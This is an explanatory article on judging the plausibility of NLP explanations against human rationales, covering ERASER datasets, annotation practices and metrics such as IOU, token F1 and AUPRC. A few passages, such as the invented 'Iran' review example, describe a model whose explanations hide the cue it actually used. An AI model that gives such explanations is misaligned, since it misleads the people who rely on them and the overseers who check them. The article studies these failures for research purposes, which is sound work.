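# Measuring the plausibility of explanations through agreement with human rationales

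## What does it mean for an explanation to be plausible?

Models that classify text or answer questions usually don't give reasons for their outputs, so researchers have developed many methods for explaining them. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its output. Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing an explanation with the reasons people give for the same decision, so their conclusions depend on how they make that comparison and how they interpret a good score.

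A rationale is the part of an input that a person or a method marks as the reason for a label. For example, *ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a software library for comparing explanation methods, tests a sentiment classifier on the film review "Great movie for a great nap!" The classifier gave the label "positive" a probability of 0.92, but most human readers would call the review negative. If one of them marked the word "nap" as the reason, that word would be their rationale.

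To find out which words drove the model's output, Attanasio and colleagues applied several attribution methods. An attribution method gives each token (a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads text) a score for its importance to the model's output. Three of the methods gave these scores for "positive", where a negative number means that the token pulled the model away from that label:

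| Token | SHAP | LIME | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.35 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| movie | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.17 |
| for | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| a | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| great | 0.35 | −0.24 | 0.14 |
| nap | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| ! | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

LIME and the gradient method both rank "nap" first, as the reader did. SHAP gives "nap" no weight and puts most of the weight on the two uses of "great". SHAP therefore agrees least with the reader, but its scores are the easiest to believe as an account of this output, because a model that reacts to "great" regardless of context would call the review positive. LIME's scores are baffling. Read literally, they mean that the model called the review positive because of "nap" and in spite of "great".

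The methods compute their scores differently. Gradients measure how much the output would change if the numbers representing a token changed very slightly. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input, fits a simple model to the results and takes the scores from that simple model. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. A token's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that token is added, taken over every order in which the tokens could be added.

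Attention weights are another common source of scores. A model computes them while processing a text, and they set how much each token's representation contributes to the next step. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of datasets with human rationales, warn that each representation already mixes in information from other tokens, so a high weight on "nap" need not mean that the word itself mattered. Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), searched for alternative attention weights that left predictions almost unchanged, and on one film review they found a set that moved the output by only 0.005. Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), replied that this test detaches the weights from the parts of the network that compute them.

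The reader's mark on "nap" is a hard rationale, a yes or no for each token, while the scores in the table are soft. Human rationales can also be soft, for instance when each token's weight is the share of annotators who chose it. To compare soft scores with a hard rationale, researchers can keep only the few highest-scoring tokens. Attanasio and colleagues keep as many as people marked on average in the dataset. With a cut-off of one token, LIME and the gradient method would match the reader's mark here, and SHAP would not. Researchers can also skip the cut-off and score the whole ranking, as DeYoung and colleagues do for soft scores. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, uses both kinds of measure.

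### Why people can judge one property and not the other

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. These definitions, which researchers were still using in late 2026, come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper about natural language processing (NLP). *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) had already distinguished persuasive explanations from descriptive ones.

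An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model, or the reverse. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a component, added to a model, that learns from human-written explanations to produce text about the model's decisions. The text will sound right, but nothing guarantees that it describes the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in a system where one component puts a model's internal activations into words and another rebuilds the activations from those words. The words could become a code that the second component decodes perfectly but no person can read.

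Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful. Anyone who already understood how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. For much the same reason, nobody can write down the correct explanations to test against. A person who approves of highlighted words is judging plausibility, because they are reporting that the words fit their own reading of the text.

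Using gold labels, the answers that a dataset treats as correct, reintroduces the same human expectations. An explanation method has to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. The reader's rationale for the nap review supports "negative", so it records what the model should have noticed and doesn't help explain why the model output "positive".

This argument is strongest for models that nobody understands, which include most of the models worth explaining. A researcher who plants a shortcut in the training data and checks that the model uses it knows roughly what a good explanation should highlight. But the researcher is then judging the explanation against the planted shortcut, not against human opinion about the text.

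Testing whether explanations help people do a task does not get around the problem either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the more sensible-looking explanations and so make better decisions with the system than without it, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on.

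In their courtroom example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" here. A convincing explanation removes the grounds for doubt that an absurd one would give the judge, whatever the model actually relied on.

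Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, show how this could happen without anyone intending it. Their invented film review reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." One part of the model selects words, having learned to imitate human rationales, and a second part predicts the sentiment from those words alone. In the training data, "Iran" is even more strongly associated with negative reviews than "disappointed" is. The first part therefore infers "negative" from "Iran" but sends "disappointed" to the second part, since people avoid citing a country as a reason. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" flips the prediction, but a user sees only what looks like an innocent mistake about the word "disappointed". Jacovi and Goldberg also object to the word "rationale" because it attributes a human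 intent to the selection of words that the model may not have.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

If people cannot judge faithfulness, it has to be measured another way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that a model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers rely on proxies that make different assumptions. Two of the most widely used come from DeYoung and colleagues, who built on earlier work. Both delete words and measure how the model's confidence changes. Here, m(x) is the probability that the model gives its predicted class on the full input x, and r is the rationale. Both measures track the probability of that same class after words are deleted.

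comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when the rationale is removed. A large fall suggests that the model relied on those words. Sufficiency is the fall when only the rationale is kept. A small fall is better here, so a low sufficiency score means that the rationale suffices. If deleting both "great"s from the nap review lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.92 to 0.40, and keeping only the two "great"s gave 0.85, comprehensiveness would be 0.52 and sufficiency 0.07, both good scores. Either score can be negative if the model's confidence rises on the shortened text.

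For soft scores, researchers repeat the calculation at several cut-offs and average the results. Attanasio and colleagues did this for the real review. SHAP scored 0.41 for comprehensiveness and 0.09 for sufficiency, the gradient method 0.34 and 0.21, and LIME 0.01 and 0.53. LIME's top token was the word a human reader would probably mark, but deleting the tokens it favoured barely changed the model's output. One sentence isn't enough to judge LIME, which did particularly well on the same two measures across the datasets in *ERASER*.

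The two measures can also contradict each other. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a toy model that has four input features and gives the full input a score equivalent to a probability of 1.00. Two of their explanations, each selecting two features, come out like this once the scores are converted to probabilities:

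| Features selected | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Features 3 and 4 are the more faithful explanation when measured by comprehensiveness, but features 2 and 3 are when measured by sufficiency. Neither result is a measurement error, because comprehensiveness tests whether the model can still make its prediction without the rationale, while sufficiency tests whether it can do so from the rationale alone. Saying that one method is more faithful than another therefore means little unless we also say which measure was used.

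### Agreement in advance and verdicts on the spot

Plausibility has a similar ambiguity, but people notice it less. Researchers usually measure plausibility in one of two quite different ways, both of which Jacovi and Goldberg mention. Some compare the model's highlights with a rationale that a person wrote without seeing any explanation from the model. Others show people the explanation and ask what they think of it.

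Only a person's verdict on an explanation fits the definition directly, since "convincing" means convincing to somebody. Agreement with an existing rationale is a proxy. Its great advantage is that annotators do the work once, and any number of methods can then be compared with their rationales. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) considers this kind of annotation suitable for uncontentious tasks such as detecting objects in images. For complicated tasks, where different groups of people may annotate differently, it turns to user studies instead. The definition has also drifted somewhat. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), which deals with explanations from large language models, counts an explanation as plausible if it is "coherent with human reasoning and understanding", which is closer to resembling human reasoning than to persuading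 a human.

Agreement with human rationales can be a very misleading substitute for people's direct judgments of plausibility. *UNIREX* (2021), a paper on training models to produce rationales, compares four methods on film-review sentences using both measures. Its agreement scores are AUPRC, which rates how well a method ranks the human-marked tokens above the rest, and token F1, which rates the overlap between two sets of tokens. For the direct judgments, five annotators saw 50 sentences, each with a rationale and the model's predicted label, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the rationale fitted the prediction.

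| Method | AUPRC | Token F1 | Mean rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIREX (DLM-FP) | 85.8 | 72.8 | 3.96 |
| A2R+P | 85.6 | 71.0 | 2.97 |
| SGT+P | 50.4 | 51.0 | 3.64 |
| UNIREX (AA-FP) | 47.6 | 50.2 | 3.26 |

A2R+P scores almost as high as the best method on agreement with human rationales, but annotators rated it lowest, below two methods that agree with human rationales far less. The human rationales received an average rating of 4.00.

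This is the gold-label problem again, because annotators write rationales for the correct label. A2R+P had learned to reproduce such rationales, but its own predictions were often wrong. For the sentence "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description", the human rationale is "bad" and "ridiculous". A2R+P highlighted much the same words but predicted "positive", and all five annotators gave its explanation the lowest possible rating. A similar highlight from UNIREX (DLM-FP), which predicted "negative", received an average rating of 4.8. The study is small, and the annotators agreed only slightly with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The finer differences in the ratings therefore deserve little weight, but the A2R+P result does not depend on them.

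One way to avoid the mismatch is to compute attribution scores for the correct label even when the model chose another, as Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) do in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. Both rationales then concern the same label, but when the model is wrong, the scores explain an output it did not give. They accept that agreement with people does not necessarily mean that the scores explain the model's predictions, and assume only that users will find such explanations easier to understand.

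An explanation's agreement with human rationales can differ from a reader's judgment of its plausibility, even when the model's prediction is correct. DeYoung and colleagues note that human rationales are generally enough to justify a label without covering all the evidence for it. For example, an annotator might mark only two of the five damning phrases in a hostile review. A method that highlights just one of the other three gets no credit for overlap, though that phrase might persuade a reader.

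Researchers measure plausibility in four ways. They count the overlap between highlighted tokens and a human rationale, compare attribution scores with where people's eyes rest as they read, or ask people to rate explanations or choose between them. When an explanation is written in sentences rather than marked in the input, they score the text itself. Overlap and gaze both measure agreement with data collected from people beforehand, while ratings and preferences record people's judgments of the explanations. Scores for free text can do either, depending on whether the researcher compares the text with one that a person wrote earlier or asks a judge to evaluate it.

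## How are human rationales collected, and what do they record?

Researchers first collected rationales as training data. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had annotators mark the phrases that supported their labels so that a classifier of film reviews could learn from fewer examples. Marking phrases roughly doubled the time per review for three of the four annotators, although it was expected to add little work because they already had to read each review and find reasons for their label. On average, each annotator marked between 5 and 11 phrases per review.

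Zaidan and colleagues used a marked phrase by deleting it from the review and training the classifier to be less confident about the shortened version than about the original. With 1,600 training reviews, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%.

Gaps in the marking do little harm here. Zaidan and colleagues told annotators to mark enough phrases to support the label convincingly, but not to go out of their way to mark everything, and let them skim the plot summaries. Using rationales for only half of the reviews gave almost the same accuracy (91.7%). The team suspected that lazy annotators might be better than thorough ones, because the phrases people notice first may be the most useful for training the classifier.

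In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) treat a rationale as a noisy record of someone's reasons. Their statistical model of an annotator accounts for personal highlighting habits as well as the words that support the label. For example, some people avoid ending a highlight in the middle of a phrase, and some cover several nearby cues with one long highlight. A rationale may therefore include words that played no part in the person's decision and leave out words that mattered a lot.

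DeYoung and colleagues later included these film reviews in *ERASER* and scored explanation methods by their agreement with the marked phrases. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, list both uses and a third, which is training models to explain themselves. The uses often overlap. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses human rationales both to train a model's attention weights and to judge how plausible those weights are. A good score then partly measures how well the model learned to imitate its annotators.

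### The seven ERASER datasets

*ERASER* is still the usual starting point. In May 2026 *Disagreeing Rationales* described its framework as the common way to evaluate explanations in hate speech detection. Its seven datasets have little in common beyond the fact that people marked evidence in them:

| Dataset | Task | Average tokens per text | What people marked | Did they mark all the evidence? |
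|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Say whether a medical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 4,761 | Snippets | Only in a re-annotated subset |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | Passages | Only in a re-annotated subset |
| Movie Reviews | Say whether a review is positive or negative | 774 | Words and phrases | Only in the re-annotated test set |
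| FEVER | Say whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | Sentences | More or less |
| MultiRC | Say whether an answer to a question about a text is true | 303 | Sentences | More or less |
| CoS-E | Choose one of five answers to a commonsense question | 28 | Words | More or less |
| e-SNLI | Say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 | Words | More or less |

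The last column gives the view of DeYoung and colleagues, which others dispute.

Some of these markings were first collected for purposes other than explaining a label. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that the creators of MultiRC asked for sentence numbers to check that each question needed more than one sentence. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reuses a dataset in which people had labelled the names of persons, places and organisations, turning it into a task of predicting whether a sentence contains, for example, a person's name. That name then serves as the rationale.

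It is also hard to find out how people produced the rationales. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) checked the documentation of all seven datasets. For the three that DeYoung and colleagues re-annotated, Chiang and Lee found a description of the workers but not the detailed instructions. For the other four, they found the instructions but nothing about the workers' qualifications or pay.

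### Enough evidence or all of it

An annotator who stops after finding enough evidence produces a much shorter rationale than one who looks for all of it. In the Movie Reviews validation set, the original rationales cover 7.45% of the text. When DeYoung and colleagues had people mark all the evidence in 50 reviews, the share was 19.10%. For Evidence Inference, the share rose from 1.38% to 4.47%.

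How thoroughly annotators mark evidence affects both recall, the share of the human rationale that a method finds, and precision, the share of the method's highlights that the human rationale contains. Suppose one annotator marks 75 tokens in a 1,000-token review, and a more thorough one marks 191, including the same 75. A method that highlights only the 75 has a recall of 100% against the first annotator and 39% against the second. A method that highlights all 191 has perfect recall against both, but its precision against the first annotator is 39% because the other 116 tokens count as mistakes. DeYoung and colleagues therefore treat recall as a direct measure of whether a method found all the evidence only where annotators marked all of it, and call it a noisy measure where they did not.

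Researchers disagree about which datasets are complete. DeYoung and colleagues count FEVER as more or less complete, while Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, do not. Both groups count e-SNLI as complete, but Wiegreffe and Marasović disagree because, for some labels, its creators accepted explanations that gave only one piece of evidence. Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that nobody should judge completeness from a general description of how a dataset was made.

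A rationale doesn't have to be complete to be valid. If "great" appears twice in a review, marking one of them is enough to justify the label. But a model may have relied on the other, so deleting the marked one may not lower its confidence, which would make the comprehensiveness score low. Methods that aim for high comprehensiveness therefore highlight both, which lowers their precision when the human rationale marks only one. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend that researchers collect complete rationales if they want to measure both plausibility and faithfulness.

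### How instructions shape rationales

In e-SNLI, annotators compared a premise with a hypothesis. If the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), they had to mark at least one word in the premise. If the two conflict (contradiction), they had to mark at least one word in each. If neither holds (neutral), they could mark words only in the hypothesis.

Wiegreffe and Marasović give an example of a neutral pair, with the premise "A shirtless man wearing white shorts" and the hypothesis "A man in white shorts is running on the sidewalk." The pair is neutral because the premise doesn't say whether the man is running, and annotators can't highlight a missing word. They highlighted words as a step towards writing a sentence, which was their real justification.

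Annotators for e-SNLI were also asked to concentrate on "non-obvious elements" and not on words that the hypothesis repeats from the premise. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025) compares attention weights with the resulting highlights. A method that highlights the repeated words tends to score badly on such a test, even if readers would find those words convincing.

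In WikiAttack, a set of Wikipedia comments, students highlighted the parts of each comment that they considered personal attacks. A comment without an attack has nothing to highlight, because the only reason for its label is that no attack is present.

Carton and colleagues measured how much people marked in WikiAttack, in four of the *ERASER* datasets and in SST, a collection of short film review snippets:

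| Dataset | Words per text | Words marked | Average share marked | Difference between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | 51.8 | 6.5 | 19.1% | Attack 35%, no attack under 5% |
| SST | 19.3 | 6.5 | 34.6% | Small |
| Movie Reviews | 774.3 | 82.4 | 11.3% | Small |
| MultiRC | 321.7 | 69.8 | 22.9% | Small |
| FEVER | 320.7 | 53.6 | 24.0% | Small |
| e-SNLI | 21.3 | 5.0 | 25.2% | Entailment almost 40%, neutral 16% |

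The SST figures use rationales that Carton and colleagues derived from people's sentiment ratings of individual phrases, rather than rationales that people marked. Their rule picked out the phrases with stronger sentiment than any of their parts.

Differences in rationale length between classes can distort a score. If the cut-off is the average length of the human rationales, a method highlights about 5 words in every e-SNLI pair. Entailment pairs have about 8 marked words on average, so even a perfect ranking would miss about 3 of them. Neutral pairs have about 3, so the method would have to highlight about 2 words that no annotator chose.

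Smaller differences in the wording of the question can also affect which words annotators mark. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2022) compares the questions researchers have asked annotators. Zaidan and colleagues asked for the most important words that would tell someone to see a film, or not to see it. A later sentiment study asked for all the words that reflect the sentiment. "The photography is lovely" reflects a positive sentiment, but it might not persuade anyone to see the film. Both questions also leave out evidence against the label, although many reviews mix praise and criticism, and the label depends on which outweighs the other.

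Some instructions discourage annotators from reusing evidence. *MFTCXplain* (2025), a dataset about moral judgments in hate speech, encouraged annotators not to use the same rationale for several moral labels. A phrase that supports two labels may therefore appear under only one in the data.

### An experiment with workers and wording

Chiang and Lee tested these effects directly. They took 100 clear-cut examples from CoS-E and 100 from SST-2, a version of SST with two labels. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to mark the important words. Three workers annotated each example after seeing the correct answer.

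Chiang and Lee first varied who could take part. Employers on the platform approve or reject each piece of work, and Chiang and Lee required workers to have a minimum approval rate of 80%, 90% or 95%. At the 80% threshold, about 17% of the CoS-E annotations had no words marked, although the instructions warned that such work would be rejected. At 95%, this fell to about 1.7%, but some workers still marked only the first word or random words like "the" and "is". Workers with the platform's "Master" qualification weren't reliably better.

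For the second experiment, Chiang and Lee picked good workers by hand and gave them seven versions of the instructions. These are the results for four of the versions on SST-2. The last two columns show how well two attribution methods agreed with the workers, as a Cohen's kappa (0 is again chance), taking the closest of the three workers for each text:

| Instruction | Share of words marked | Function words among them | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
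|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark words whose removal would lower your confidence | 21% | 10% | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Mark parts that support the sentiment | 32% | 24% | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Mark words that support the sentiment | 36% | 21% | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Mark supporting parts, with examples of long highlights | 45% | 28% | 0.41 | 0.34 |

For the same texts and labels, rationales were twice as long under one instruction as under another. The instruction also changed which method scored higher, which a researcher using only one of them could not have noticed. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, clearly beats the plain gradient method in the first row and clearly loses to it in the last.

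With 100 texts, the narrower gaps may be noise. The wording of the instructions can change how methods with similar scores rank, but on CoS-E the gradient method stayed far ahead of Integrated Gradients under all seven instructions.

### Evidence is not the whole explanation

Highlights are only one kind of explanation that people can give. Wiegreffe and Marasović distinguish them from free-text explanations and from structured ones, such as chains of facts leading to an answer. Tan instead sorts explanations by whether they convey evidence, a proximal mechanism or a procedure. In one of his examples, the claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, and the evidence is two sentences, one that introduces the album and one that begins "It was released on July 1, 1997". The proximal mechanism is the reasoning that connects this evidence to the label, namely that "It" refers to the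 album and the date is when the album came out. A procedure is a rule that someone could follow, such as looking for "and his wife" between two names to find married couples.

Highlights record only the evidence, so two annotators could mark the same sentences but connect them to the label in different ways. A model could also rely on those sentences through a shortcut that neither annotator would accept. Tan says that "evidence alone does not explain", though he thinks it may still be useful for training and evaluation.

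Tan also doubts that people can always report their reasons. Most people can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain why. Psychologists have found that people often describe their own thinking inaccurately, and that they cite legitimate grounds for preferences that rest on illegitimate ones, such as race. Wiegreffe and Marasović add that annotators often have to explain a label somebody else chose. If they are unsure about the label, their rationale is at best a hypothesis. The two recommend having the same person choose the label and mark the rationale, or at least asking annotators whether they agree with the label.

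### Reasons for the correct label

DeYoung and colleagues' *ERASER* supplies human rationales only for the gold labels. As with the nap review, this means that when the model is wrong, there is no human rationale for its answer. Comparing its explanation with the rationale for the correct label can then be seriously misleading.

If a model labels an abusive WikiAttack comment "no attack", the human rationale consists of the insults, so an explanation would score best by highlighting those insults as the reason the comment is harmless. If the model labels a harmless comment an attack, the human rationale is empty, and no highlight can match it.

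The more often a model is wrong, the more often the human rationale justifies an answer that the model didn't give. When DeYoung and colleagues tested attribution methods on Movie Reviews, their model scored 0.97 on the task, so this problem rarely arose. On CoS-E, their model answered 48.7% of the questions correctly, so the problem affected about half of them.

Overlap can't reveal the mismatch, because people sometimes cite the same words for opposite labels. In the study by Zaidan and colleagues, two annotators each marked part of a sentence beginning "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together", one as a reason to call the review positive and the other as a reason to call it negative.

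The same difficulty arises with free-text explanations. *ZARA* (2023) follows the usual definition, under which an explanation can be plausible even if the model's answer is wrong. *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts* (2021) asks people to rate explanations only for correct answers, on the grounds that an explanation of a wrong answer is expected to be false. Limiting comparisons with human rationales to correct answers would make them fairer, but it would leave out the model's mistakes, which are often what people most want explained.

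Another option is to collect rationales for the other labels too. Wiegreffe and Marasović suggest this as a source of training data, and it would also provide human rationales to compare with the model's explanation when the model is wrong. People could probably supply them, since Tan notes that they readily explain incorrect labels. He takes this as a reason to be sceptical of human explanations in general, because a person's ability to justify a label is poor evidence that the label is right.

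## How is agreement with a human rationale turned into a number?

Take the invented sentence "A dull, painfully slow film that wastes a very good cast." It has 13 tokens, counting the comma and the full stop. A person labels it negative and marks four of them: "dull", "painfully", "slow" and "wastes". An attribution method then scores every token for the same label. These are its six highest scores, with the precision and recall of the ranking down to each row:

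| Rank | Token | Score | Did the person mark it? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dull | 0.30 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | slow | 0.24 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | good | 0.18 | No | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | wastes | 0.14 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | film | 0.10 | No | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 6 | painfully | 0.07 | Yes | 0.67 | 1.00 |

To compare two sets of tokens, a researcher keeps only the top k tokens in this ranking. Usually, k is the average length of the human rationales in the dataset. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) use k = 5 for *HateXplain*, a dataset of social media posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. Their annotators marked an average of about 5.5 tokens in each hateful or offensive post, and posts average 23.4 tokens. With k = 5, the method's rationale for the film sentence is "dull", "slow", "good", "wastes" and "film".

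### Overlap between two sets of tokens

Let H be the set of tokens that the person marked and M the set that the method picked. The basic measures are:

IOU = |H ∩ M| / |H ∪ M|

precision = |H ∩ M| / |M|

recall = |H ∩ M| / |H|

token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Intersection over union (IOU) is the number of tokens that both the person and the method chose, divided by the number that either chose. The person marked four tokens, the method picked five, and they share three, so the union has six and IOU is 3/6 = 0.50. Precision is 3/5 = 0.60 and recall is 3/4 = 0.75, which gives a token F1 of 0.67.

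For a single pair of rationales, IOU and token F1 carry the same information. Token F1 simplifies to 2|H ∩ M| / (|H| + |M|), and the union has |H| + |M| − |H ∩ M| tokens. Substituting one into the other gives

token F1 = 2 × IOU / (1 + IOU)

An IOU of 0.50 therefore always corresponds to a token F1 of 0.67, so a paper that reports a token F1 of 0.67 hasn't found better agreement than one that reports an IOU of 0.50. On a single text, the two measures also rank explanations identically. The rankings can differ only when a researcher applies a threshold, breaks the rationales into spans or averages over several texts.

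### Several scores called "IOU F1"

DeYoung and colleagues borrowed IOU from computer vision because they thought exact matching was too harsh. One extra token prevents an exact match but usually doesn't change the meaning. They count a predicted span as a match if its IOU with any human span is above 0.5, and calculate an F1 score from the matches. In the simplest version, span precision is the share of predicted spans that match, span recall is the share of human spans that are matched, and IOU F1 is their harmonic mean.

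If each unbroken run of tokens counts as a span, the person marked three spans: "dull", "painfully slow" and "wastes". The method's five tokens form four spans: "dull", "slow film", "wastes" and "good". Two of these match exactly. "Slow film" and "painfully slow" share one of their three distinct tokens, so their IOU is 0.33, too low to count as a match. Span precision is 2/4, span recall is 2/3, and IOU F1 is 0.57.

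EvalxNLP's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation of a software framework for comparing explanation methods, defines IOU F1 differently. The score is the share of texts whose IOU, computed over all the selected tokens in the text together, is at least 0.5. Despite its name, it doesn't use precision or recall.

Suppose the researcher now drops "film", the method's lowest-ranked pick, by setting k to 4. The measures respond very differently:

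| Measure | Five tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| IOU | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Token F1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Does the text match if IOU must exceed 0.5? | No | Yes |
| Does the text match if IOU must be at least 0.5? | Yes | Yes |
| Span IOU F1, more than 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Span IOU F1, at least 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.86 |

Removing one wrong word turns a failure into a success under the first matching rule but has no effect under the second. The last two rows differ because "slow" alone covers exactly half of "painfully slow".

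*A sharper definition of alignment for Panoptic Quality* describes a rule for image segmentation that matches a predicted region with a true one only if their IOU exceeds 0.5. The strict inequality ensures that each region matches at most one other, as long as regions within each set don't overlap. If an IOU of exactly 0.5 also counted, two separate halves of a region would both match it. Text rationales are so short that their IOU is often exactly 0.5, with one token shared out of two, or two out of four.

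*Disagreeing Rationales* gives two definitions of IOU F1. The main text describes it with a threshold, but the appendix defines it as 2 × IOU / (1 + IOU), which is the same as token F1. The reported scores don't fit the appendix definition, which would make the two metrics equal on every text. One model has an IOU F1 of 0.530 and a token F1 of 0.681. Averaging IOU over the texts before applying the formula could make the scores differ, but IOU F1 would then be higher than token F1, and in these results it is always lower.

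The results table in *Disagreeing Rationales* also includes the original HateXplain model, with scores that match, to three decimal places, the ones Mathew and colleagues published. These scores were probably copied rather than recalculated, so the rows may not all use the same formula.

Other researchers skip the threshold. The code of ferret, the library by Attanasio and colleagues, returns plain IOU. Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) also use plain IOU in *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, where they average it over texts and call the result plausibility.

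The choice of metric can reverse a comparison. In Mathew and colleagues' results, attention weights from BERT, a widely used language model, score 0.497 on token F1, while LIME applied to an older type of network scores 0.385. On IOU F1, the older network leads by 0.167 to 0.130. IOU F1 depends on how many rationales overlap enough to pass a threshold, so a method with mediocre overlap everywhere can lose to one whose overlap is usually poor but occasionally very good.

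DeYoung and colleagues report an even sharper reversal on Movie Reviews. They trained a model that selects words and then classifies the review from those words alone. When they also trained the selection on human rationales, the model scored 0.124 on IOU F1 and 0.285 on token F1. Without that training, it scored 0.012 and 0.322. The model trained without human rationales matches them slightly better token by token but almost never reproduces a phrase, probably because it picks scattered words.

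### Scoring the whole ranking

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) does not require a cut-off. The researcher goes down the ranking one token at a time, plots precision against recall at each step, and measures the area under the resulting curve. In the film sentence, "painfully" ranks sixth, so it earns the method no credit at k = 5, but ranking it above the remaining seven tokens still raises the AUPRC.

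There are two common ways to compute the area. With P and R for precision and recall at rank i:

step rule: sum of (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) × Pᵢ

trapezoidal rule: sum of (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) × (Pᵢ + Pᵢ₋₁) / 2

The step rule uses the precision at each newly found human token. The trapezoidal rule joins the precision-recall points with straight lines, starting from a precision of 1 at a recall of 0. For the film sentence, the step rule gives 0.85 and the trapezoidal rule gives 0.84, but the choice of rule matters a great deal when tokens have equal scores.

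AUPRC and IOU F1 scores can be almost unrelated. Across roughly ten model configurations on HateXplain, *Disagreeing Rationales* reports a correlation of 0.78 between IOU F1 and token F1, 0.50 between token F1 and AUPRC, and 0.01 between IOU F1 and AUPRC. On a Portuguese dataset, the three figures are 0.90, 0.65 and 0.35. Ten configurations is a very small sample, and the AUPRC scores use soft human rationales while the other two measures use hard ones, which may partly explain the lower correlations with AUPRC. Still, a claim that one model is "more plausible" based on one measure could easily fail on another.

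### What would a random explanation score?

If a method ranks tokens at random, its expected precision at any depth is the share of tokens that the person marked, so its AUPRC is roughly that share. The AUPRC is somewhat higher for short texts, because a marked token ranked first by chance counts with a precision of 1. In the film sentence, the person marked 31% of the 13 tokens, and random rankings have an average AUPRC of 0.43 under the step rule and 0.37 under the trapezoidal rule.

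DeYoung and colleagues scored random rankings on all seven of their datasets. The shares below come from the validation sets. The share for Movie Reviews comes from the thorough re-annotation, because annotators annotated the test set in the same way.

| Dataset | Share of tokens marked | AUPRC of random scores |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 1.4% | 0.014 |
| BoolQ | 7.1% | 0.074 |
| MultiRC | 18.5% | 0.186 |
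| FEVER | 21.6% | 0.244 |
| Movie Reviews | 19.1% | 0.259 |
| e-SNLI | 25.6% | 0.357 |
| CoS-E | 27.1% | 0.594 |

An AUPRC of 0.50 would be about 36 times the chance level on Evidence Inference but below chance on CoS-E, so raw scores from different datasets can't be compared. LIME's 0.513 on e-SNLI and attention's 0.417 on Movie Reviews are each about 0.16 above their random baselines, even though the raw scores differ by about 0.10.

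The share of marked tokens predicts the random baseline well for the longer texts but badly for CoS-E. CoS-E's short texts explain only a little of the difference. With 28 tokens, 27% of them marked, random rankings should average between 0.31 and 0.35, but the reported figure is 0.594, so something else in the data or the calculation must be raising it. Researchers are better off running random scores through their own code than estimating the baseline from the share of marked tokens.

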